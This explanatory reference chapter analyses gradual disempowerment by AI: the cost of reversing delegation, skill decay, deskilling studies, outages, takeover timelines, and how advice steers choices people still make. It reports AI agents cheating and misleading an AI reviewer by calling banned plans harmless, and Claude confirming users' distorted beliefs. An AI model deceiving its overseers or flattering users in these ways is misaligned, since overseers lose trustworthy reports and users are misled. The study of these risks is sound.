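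Competition can make it too expensive for a company to take decisions back from its AI, even if it has the staff. At $300 a day each, the 828 extra buyers would cost about $248,000 a day, or 57% of the company's profit if profit equals 4% of purchasing. Taking back only the large orders would cost 2.5% of profit in wages, but the total rises to about 25% if the AI also gets prices 1% lower than the buyers can. A rival that keeps its AI avoids these costs. If every firm in the industry withdrew together, they could pass much of the cost on to customers, but they would first have to reach the kind of agreement that the boards in Critch's story never reach.

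Many users may depend on the same few models, so that nobody has an alternative when one of them fails. Regulators measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Ten AI purchasing products with 10% of the market each give an index of 1,000, well below that threshold. But if seven of them run on one company's model and three on another's, the index for the underlying models is 5,800. A company that picked two of the ten products at random, intending one as a backup, would have about an even chance of getting the same model twice.

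| What makes withdrawal hard | Measure | Purchasing department |
|---|---|---|
| Skills decay | Months since the last drill without AI, and the change in results | No drills so far |
| Staff and fallback systems disappear | Time to restore manual operation | 1 month for 91% of spending, 21 months for all of it |
| Competitors punish whoever withdraws | Share of profit lost by a firm that withdraws alone | 2.5% to 25% for large orders, at least 57% for all |
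| Users share the same models | Concentration index, counted by underlying model | 5,800 |

The measures in the table and the threshold that follows are this reference's own. A delegated decision can no longer be taken back when returning it to humans would take longer than the organisation can go without anyone making it. With six weeks of stock, the company's purchasing staff can resume placing large orders in time, but with two weeks they can't. Stock exchanges can halt trading for 15 minutes because few people are harmed by waiting that long to sell a share. Hospitals and power grids can tolerate much less interruption.

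### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned the decay of skills into a pair of equations. H is human capability and D is the fraction of tasks that people delegate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part of the equation describes learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do, so it includes 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The constant α sets the speed of learning, and ε is a small capacity to relearn from nothing. The second part describes forgetting, which happens at speed β and increases with delegation.

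Take α = 0.013, β = 0.004, ε = 0.01 and H = 0.64. Learning is then 0.013 × 0.65 × 0.36 × (1 − D), or about 0.00304 × (1 − D), and forgetting is 0.004 × 0.64 × D, or 0.00256 × D. They balance when

D = 0.00304 / (0.00304 + 0.00256) ≈ 0.54.

Capability therefore falls once people delegate more than about 54% of their tasks.

The 54% balance point is, strictly, a level of internet access rather than of delegation to AI. Park and colleagues had no data on delegation, so they used the share of people with internet access instead. They estimated α and β from the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. The estimate is also imprecise, because the 95% range for α (0.008 to 0.038) puts the balance point anywhere from 42% to 78% if β stays the same. With the values the paper uses in its simulations (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03), the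 balance point is 38%.

Capability also does not necessarily collapse once delegation passes the balance point. It eventually settles at about 0.70 if delegation stays at 50%, 0.30 at 70%, and 0.04 at 80%, so the dangerous range begins well above 54%. The decline is very slow. If one unit of time is a year, as the PISA data suggest, delegating 80% of tasks would reduce capability by only about 2% over the first decade.

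The second equation describes how delegation itself changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, and D̄ is the average level of delegation in the population. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. γ sets the speed of the first effect, and δ sets the strength of the second. The factor (1 − D)D makes the change slow when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates. The equations form a loop in which delegation erodes skill, which widens the gap between the AI and the person, which encourages more delegation.

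### The claimed collapse at 0.85

Park and colleagues report that human capability collapses abruptly once K reaches about 0.85. They simulated 100 people over 200 steps, 50 times for each value of K. With K below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95.

In the equations, full skill with no delegation is stable for every K below 1, so there is no such cliff at 0.85. People who drift slightly away from that state return to it. Full dependence is stable at any K. A dividing line separates the two states, and the side people start on determines where they end up. In the simulations, random variation can push people across the line before K reaches 1.

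The result depends heavily on where the simulated people start. They begin with a capability of about 0.8 and already delegate about 10% of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is better than they are from the first step. When the paper starts the equations from a capability of 0.95 and 2% delegation, capability stays near 1 for every K below 1. The threshold stays between about 0.82 and 0.92 in the paper's sensitivity tests, but these vary the speeds of learning, forgetting and adoption, the strength of social pressure and the range of tasks AI can do, not the starting point. A population that started out more skilled would presumably tip later or not at all.

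Park and colleagues measure K by dividing a model's scores on four tests (general knowledge, coding, medicine and law) by those of human experts. By this measure, K was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If the threshold were right and these scores measured K properly, K would have been above the threshold for more than three and a half years, but nobody has observed a general collapse of human skill in that time. The threshold therefore gives little practical warning. This doesn't refute the model, because the simulation's steps have no fixed length in months or years.

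Exam results are probably the wrong measure of K. The paper acknowledges that they may overstate real competence, and notes that a disputed bar exam score would lower GPT-4's K to 0.83. The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work, and Claude Fable 5's 15.8% success rate on it would give a K of about 0.16. Park and colleagues say that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from their model and that current evidence supports only the rates of decay.

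The paper's claim of near-irreversibility has a similar weakness. With no delegation, ε at 0.01 and α at 0.05, capability in the first equation takes about 92 units of time to recover from 0 to 0.5. The paper gives about 2,000 in one place and 78 in another. If ε is 0.25, recovery takes about 29 units. Recovery time therefore depends largely on how much capacity to relearn survives, which in turn depends on teachers, manuals and apprenticeships. Every child starts with no mathematics and learns a good deal of it within ten years because adults who know it teach it. The danger would become lasting when the last people who could teach a skill retire.

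The simulations are more useful on the effects of practice. With K at 0.9 and no practice requirement, capability ends at 0.16. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises it to 0.31, which the paper describes as preserving 92% more capability. This is still less than a third of full capability, and getting above one half takes a 40% requirement. Random AI failures also help by forcing people to work unaided, but the AI has to be unavailable a quarter of the time to raise capability from 0.13 to 0.35. A service that works 99.5% of the time would give its users less than two days of practice a year.

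### Students, endoscopists and pilots

To show that the model fits real skills, Park and colleagues calculated a forgetting rate, β, for students, doctors, pilots and users of satellite navigation, each from a single reported decline and the time over which it supposedly happened. Any decline would give a value for β, so this can't test the model, as they acknowledge. The PISA comparison is a better test because it has 102 data points and only three fitted constants. But countries' scores differ from each other far more than any one country's scores change, so a model that starts each country near its own first result could fit well even if it got the changes wrong.

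The model relies on stronger conclusions than the original studies support. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help during mathematics practice. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, one group used a chat interface much like ChatGPT, another used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had only its usual resources, such as the textbook. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but when the researchers took it away, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than students who had never had it.

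The students were practising material they had not yet mastered, so the experiment shows that they learned less, not that they lost a skill they once had. The version that gave hints raised practice grades by 127% and largely removed the later harm. For a company, the result applies more to trainees than to experienced buyers. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a similar finding by Shen and Tamkin that, among 52 novice programmers, those with access to AI were worse at understanding and debugging code, especially if they used it passively.

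The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. During this later period, the centres switched the AI on or off by the day, and doctors did 734 procedures with it and 648 without it. Park and colleagues incorrectly describe the result as a decline when the AI was removed after 12 weeks of AI-assisted work.

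Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients also differed in age, sex and reasons for referral. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences and still found a decline. But the number of advanced adenomas per procedure, which matter most, barely changed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than without it a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking. It describes the field evidence for deskilling as "one contested observational study", along with small or correlational findings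 and lessons from aviation.

A later trial did remove the AI and found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the lasting gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

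The Norwegian study has the stronger design, but it included few doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did no more than 25 procedures each after the AI was gone. The results for the experienced group are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. They are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the 31% in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different things. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors.

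The figure for pilots is the weakest of the three. Park and colleagues say that 38% of airline pilots failed basic awareness tests after long use of autopilots, and they cite a paper on pilots' wandering thoughts. The number matches a result from Casner and colleagues, who found that 6 of 16 Boeing 747 pilots (38%) failed to fly the published heading in a simulator after abandoning a landing. With so few pilots, the true rate could be from about 15% to 65%. Nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so the model's assumption that almost all of them would once have passed is a guess.

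Casner and colleagues' findings help in deciding which skills to practise. The pilots' ability to read instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automation off. They did much worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next, and only one completed the navigation test without a significant error. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more mistakes. By analogy, a buyer might remember how to place an order long after losing track of which suppliers are in trouble.

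Practice did not always help. Pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings handled such readings no better than other pilots, possibly because the training repeated a few familiar failures. A company that runs the same drill every quarter could likewise score well on drill frequency and still be unprepared.

Experiments on other tasks have had mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites randomised studies in which people did worse on mathematics and reading just after brief AI help, and a study by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. The study also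 found that people's scores while using AI overstated how well they would do without it. Managers who judge their staff's skills by everyday work done with AI will therefore tend to overestimate how easily they could take a task back.

### Firms that hired people back

Some companies have already reversed course. The payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that it had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs, according to Bussewitz's (2026) Associated Press article, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI quality-control tools had not worked as well as expected. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought it could produce a high-quality product just by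 giving AI its design requirements, as Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Work AI Handed Back*.

Ford's reversal was partial, since the company still credits AI with some of its quality gains. It also depended on finding people who already had the skills. Some of the 350 it hired were former employees, and all had learned the job before the AI arrived. Ford could hire them in 2026 but might not be able to do the same in 2046 if nobody trains as a quality engineer in the meantime.

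Bussewitz points out that it is hard to know how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some surveys, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. Regretting a decision is much easier than reversing it, so the combined figure could include many companies that wanted people back but did not get them. Illingworth reports that 32% of US managers had rehired for a role they cut because of AI.

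The figure that attracted the most attention comes from a survey by SHL, which sells recruitment tests. Hong's Fortune article *‘AI rebounding’* (2026) reports that nearly 20% of US workers replaced by AI were being asked back. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) instead applies the figure to all the American workers surveyed. That would be more than 30 million people if it held for the whole US workforce, which is hard to believe. If the figure covers only workers who lost their jobs to AI, about four in five had not been asked back. The survey covered 2,036 employed adults in the US and Britain, so it excluded anyone who lost a job to AI and was still out of work.

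In the survey, 51% of the workers asked to return wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted assurances about their future security and 40% wanted to know how the company would use AI in their role. A company that budgets to rehire workers at their old salaries will probably find that taking the work back costs more than handing it to AI saved.

These cases show that companies can still undo delegation within a few years if the results are bad. They are weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, because in Kulveit and colleagues' account the AI does the work well. A company has a reason to rehire people when its chatbot annoys customers, but not when the system raises profits every quarter, even if people elsewhere lose influence because of it. If a reason appeared later, the former staff might already have retired.

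### When a shared supplier fails

Outages show what happens when many organisations lose the same service at once. On 19 July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians then had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up, while most other airlines recovered much faster. Recovering from a bad decision can therefore take far longer than withdrawing it, and companies with the same supplier can differ greatly in how well they cope.

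An outage can also disable the means of ending it. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software that overloaded the systems controlling its servers. Its engineers soon identified the cause but could not access those systems to remove the software, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were down or badly disrupted for more than four hours. Nothing was resisting the engineers, but the outage resembles the version of Christiano's correlated failure in which any response has to go through the failed systems.

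On 20 October 2025, two parts of an automated system at Amazon's cloud service interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a major database service in Virginia. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so staff had to correct it by hand, and full recovery took most of a day. Banks, messaging apps and many other services failed together, even though they had no direct connection with each other. Amazon then switched the automation off worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It could do so because its engineers still understood the system well enough to run it without the automation.

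None of these outages lasted long enough to test whether organisations could work without AI. If a chatbot is down for four hours, most users wait. A month-long outage would force organisations to find out whether they still had the staff and skills, but no major AI provider has had one. A company can learn some of this by switching off its own system in one branch for a week.

### How long control could stay half lost

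All this assumes that a society could stay for some time in a state where it has lost some control but can still recover it. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, doubted that such a state would last.

Shulman thought the post misled readers into believing that its scenarios involved no robot armies seizing control, when AI systems would end up with the military power to dispossess humanity. Christiano agreed about the influence-seeking systems. In the story of measurable goals, he didn't think robot armies were a short-term concern, because people could probably build systems that avoided obvious harm such as killing anyone. He had concentrated on the period before a takeover because it contained the last chances to prevent disaster. But he accepted that a takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps on the order of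 a year later, depending on how early alignment began to fail.

Shulman replied that such intermediate situations are unstable. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage, such as manipulation by social media systems that maximise clicks. If they can no longer reverse the damage, the loss will continue until it is nearly total. He allowed one exception, a lasting split in which AI systems take over some countries while people keep control of others. Christiano did not respond to this argument in the thread.

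Another commenter, SoerenMind, pointed out that in Shulman's optimistic scenario, partly aligned systems might also aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to improve alignment. Using AI this way would work best if people could check its solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy in the first place. Shulman's argument also assumes that people would want to reverse the damage as soon as they could. Under relative disempowerment, they might see no reason to, and a partial loss of control could then last for decades.

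If the interval is about a year, however, most measures of revocability have to be judged against that year. The purchasing department could take back its large orders in that time, but would need 21 months for the rest. Training a surgeon or a power grid engineer takes much longer than 21 months, so a country with only about a year would have to rely on people who already had the skills when the trouble began.

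It would also matter which decisions those people could take over. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that Christiano's account of correlated failure doesn't distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. He asked whether AI would need to control the military, or only basic infrastructure, for the loss to be permanent, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people dealing with them one at a time. He also argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police each other. Wei Dai answered that a catastrophe could still be the faster or surer way for them to gain more, and that Chinese military commanders had become warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination. Neither could say which functions people would need to keep, and a government would have to consider this when deciding where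 to hold its first drill without AI.

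## Influence that needs little formal authority

The conditions examined so far assume that AI gains influence by taking over decisions from people, but two other routes would need much less decision authority. AI could advise people who still make every decision themselves, or it could take over only a few decisions with wide effects, especially those about how to build the next AI systems. In either case, the decision share S could stay close to zero.

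If the purchasing department used AI only to rank suppliers, summarise their delivery records and draft the orders, S would be 0 there, because buyers would still choose every supplier. But they would be choosing from a ranking the AI made, without having read the records behind it. The investors in Christiano's story, whose advisers falsely report success, are in a more extreme version of this position.

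### Advice in private conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

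For example, when someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI system could mislead them about whether endangered species live there, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife against their own values, or draft a public comment that fails to express their view. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Deferring to a doctor who gives good advice doesn't count.

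Researchers can rarely tell from a chat what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which it rated as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking Claude whether to send a message now counts as mild, while handing over many decisions in several areas of life counts as severe. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a wide margin on a four-level scale.

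| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Lower, but above 0.01% for each |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
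| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so. Some did return after sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

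Users usually asked for this kind of help, such as a judgment on who was right in an argument or the exact words to write, and they seldom pushed back on the answer. When Claude distorted someone's beliefs, it more often confirmed what they already suspected than invented something new.

The potential for disempowerment seems to have grown. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary chats for long, so Sharma and colleagues measured the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the rise. But the people leaving ratings may have changed. If better models leave users fewer basic failures to complain about, personal conversations will make up more of the rated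 ones even if nothing else changes.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also rated conversations highly when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values or taken on judgements that weren't their own. Users therefore seem to give low ratings when they notice harm, and a company that trained its models on ratings alone could worsen harm that goes unnoticed. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and helps to train Claude, and the result was less worrying. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers the model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were.

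### Teams that compete and drift

Sharma and colleagues connect these conversations to gradual disempowerment through competition. They expect that people will have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. If the teams' work reflects human values less well but is faster or better in other ways, the teams will win. Important work could then drift away from what people value even though a person still takes part in all of it.

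Suppose two publishers each receive 10,000 manuscripts a year. Editors at the first read them all, while editors at the second read AI summaries and decide in a tenth of the time. If the summaries make unusual books sound confused, the second publisher will print fewer of them, even if its editors love unusual books and sign every contract themselves. The second publisher's lower costs may then force the first to use AI summaries too.

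The argument assumes two things that the study doesn't test. The first is that most teams drift in the same direction, which is more likely if they use the same few models. The second is that customers accept the result. A third publisher could sell unusual books to readers who miss them, unless those readers never learn what they are missing.

The conversations provide little evidence about institutions, because they come from a consumer product and the researchers saw each one in isolation, without knowing what the person did next. The standard is also based on the person's own values, whereas a purchasing manager is supposed to serve the company's aims and can do so badly while acting fully in line with their own values. Colleagues in an institution may also challenge bad advice, although that helps less if they all consulted the same model.

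For institutions, slight influence across many users may matter more than severe cases. If thousands of companies used a model that slightly favours large, well-known suppliers, small suppliers could lose a good part of their business. The effect would probably not show up in a study like this, since no single buyer would be deluded or dependent. Detecting it would require comparing organisations that use the model's advice with similar ones that don't.

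### Choosing the experiments that build AI

A choice about how to train an AI model can affect everyone who later uses it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI makes some of these choices. Its eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model under test designed each experiment and described it to a coding agent, which ran it and reported back. Every attempt had 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, 24 in all, and the model was compared with the best human attempt on each task.

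Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score, the model would typically need about 17. The 95% range runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times because results differed greatly between tasks. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

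Jaffe and Sherburn still set the aims by writing the problems and the programs that scored the answers. The model chose which experiments to run and which result to submit. No one approved those choices along the way, though people checked suspected cheating afterwards. The score took the place of approval, and the models relied on it. When the researchers hid the scoring method from two earlier Claude models on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks a drop that size could be chance.

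Real research seldom has such a clear score, and the benchmark leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this result is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI more freedom. People chose ten failures to fix, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the benchmarks for measuring success. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and learned from each other's results. Their best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

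The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people proposed ideas. That comparison favours the AI, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after submitting them, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a comparison more relevant to authority, 30 runs that began with a human's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. A person who sets the initial direction of such a project may therefore have little effect on its score.

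AI also did most of the approving. Before an agent could train anything, another copy of Opus 4.8 had to approve its code, and benchmark scores then determined how the results ranked. The two copies probably share blind spots, so Fama and Jensen's reason for separating proposals from approval applies here. A later AI check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In eight of these, the agent tried to mislead its reviewer, for instance by describing a banned plan as harmless. None of those eight reached the top three in its ranking.

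In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 help train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated test of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that test, so the true gap may be larger.

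A high score in an experiment doesn't always carry over to full-scale models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and a group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a developer that relied on the score alone would have overestimated the method.

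### Who decides what to research

At Anthropic, people still choose most of the goals. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. But AI's role in the rest of the work is growing quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this work AI does. Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, though the ratings came from Claude itself.

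AI seems weaker at judging which research is worth doing. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of safety research proposals and estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. The best model at the time scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work that human research communities later did. The AI proposals often addressed the same problems as the human work but much less often took the same concrete approaches, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

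AI proposals can also narrow the options, as a shortlist of suppliers does. The agents in the alignment study tended to converge on one kind of method for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on better versions of its own answers. A research manager choosing from those proposals would have full authority over the decision but very little variety.

### A tiny share with a large effect

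A calculation with invented figures shows how little of this influence S would record. Suppose an economy commits $30 trillion a year, and an AI developer spends $3 billion of it on training its next model. If AI picked every option in that training, it would add

$3 billion / $30 trillion = 0.0001, or 0.01%,

to S. Suppose the finished model then advises people on a fifth of the economy's decisions by value, and a quirk from its training changes the outcome of one in 100 of them. The quirk would affect

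0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2%,

of all spending. That is $60 billion a year, 20 times the amount that counted towards S. None of the $60 billion would count, because people would make the final choices. The 0.01% would also disappear in the uncertainty around S, which spans several percentage points.

The share of decisions the quirk changes, one in 100 here, matters most. If it changed only one in 2,000, it would affect no more money than was spent on training. A consistent preference would add up across every company that used the model, whereas the effects would partly cancel if the quirk made some buyers choose a worse supplier and others a better one.

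Weighting decisions by the cost of undoing them would help only a little. The developer might be able to retrain the model for another $3 billion, but that wouldn't reverse the choices people had already made with its advice.

### How often people depart from AI's suggestion

S therefore needs to be paired with a measure of influence over the choices people still make. The simplest candidate is the departure rate, the fraction of decisions in which the person's final choice differs from the AI's first suggestion. This rate is ambiguous on its own, because people may agree with a suggestion they would have chosen anyway, so it needs to be compared with what people choose when they haven't seen the suggestion.

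Let x be the departure rate when people see the suggestion, and y the rate when the system records its suggestion but hides it. The pull of the advice is

A = 1 − x / y.

A is 0 if the advice makes no difference and 1 if people who see the advice always follow it. The measure and its name are original to this reference. Like S, A should weight decisions by value.

Suppose buyers who can't see the system's suggestion choose a different supplier for 40% of orders, and buyers who can see it do so for 10%. A is then 75%, and the advice has changed at least 30% of the orders in a department where S is 0. In another department, the rates are 12% for hidden suggestions and 10% for visible ones. Buyers there reject visible suggestions as often as those in the first department, but A is only about 17% because they mostly agreed with the system already.

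The purchasing department could measure this by hiding the suggestion for randomly selected orders. With 200 hidden and 200 visible, it could estimate the 30-point difference to within about eight points. Asking buyers to write down their own choice before seeing the suggestion would be easier, but deciding first seems to make people defer less, so the test would change the behaviour it was meant to measure.

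The value of A could also settle the borderline cases in S, such as SCHUFA's credit scores. One possible rule would count advice as an AI decision when A is above 90%, though that cut-off is as arbitrary as the others proposed here.

A can understate a system's influence on buyers who have worked with it for years. They may have come to prefer what it would suggest, so they choose it even when they can't see the suggestion, and both x and y would then be low. Comparing their choices with those of people who have never used the system, or with orders from before it arrived, would partly correct for this.

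Shortlists are another problem, because a buyer who always rejects the top suggestion but picks another of the three suppliers on the screen departs from the advice every time, even though the AI has ruled out the other 397. The department should also count how often buyers without the shortlist choose a supplier that isn't on it. A also can't detect advice that only confirms what somebody already believed, which was the most common way that Claude distorted users' beliefs. The person may make the same choice with or without the advice, but become much harder to talk out of it after receiving it.

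A high A isn't necessarily bad, since the system may know more than the buyers do. To find out, the department would need to compare how the two sets of orders turned out. Anthropic made a related comparison for research in *When AI builds itself*. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The comparison included only moments when the person had chosen badly, so the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement overall. They also don't show whether the researchers would have taken its advice.

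### Whether advisers can be replaced

One objection is that people can ignore advice and replace an adviser who turns out to be wrong, as companies often do with consultants. On this view, an AI that only advises has influence only while people approve of it, and they can end that influence without breaking a contract or rebuilding a department.

This reply is good when people learn fairly soon whether the advice was good and can get different advice elsewhere, as in routine purchasing. If the recommended supplier keeps delivering late, the buyer will notice within weeks and can ignore the next recommendation. The buyer must also still know enough to choose without advice, and be allowed to do so without writing a long explanation.

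The reply is weaker when people like bad advice, because they then see no reason to look for another adviser. Most of the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs showed no regret, and users rated such conversations more highly than average. A manager who gets flattering summaries of their own strategy may also see no reason to look elsewhere until the results arrive, which could take five years for a new factory.

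Competition can also make advice hard to ignore. An editor at the second publisher may read every manuscript in full, but will then get through only a tenth as many as a colleague who relies on the summaries. The editor keeps the right to ignore the summaries but can use it only occasionally without falling behind.

In AI development, retiring an AI adviser may not end its influence, because its suggestions may have shaped the training data for its successor. A developer that keeps the old data and models can go back, but it would have to train again. It would cost less to test for this influence before training the large model. The developer could train two small models, with people choosing the data for one and AI choosing it for the other, and look for differences in behaviour that the benchmarks don't measure.
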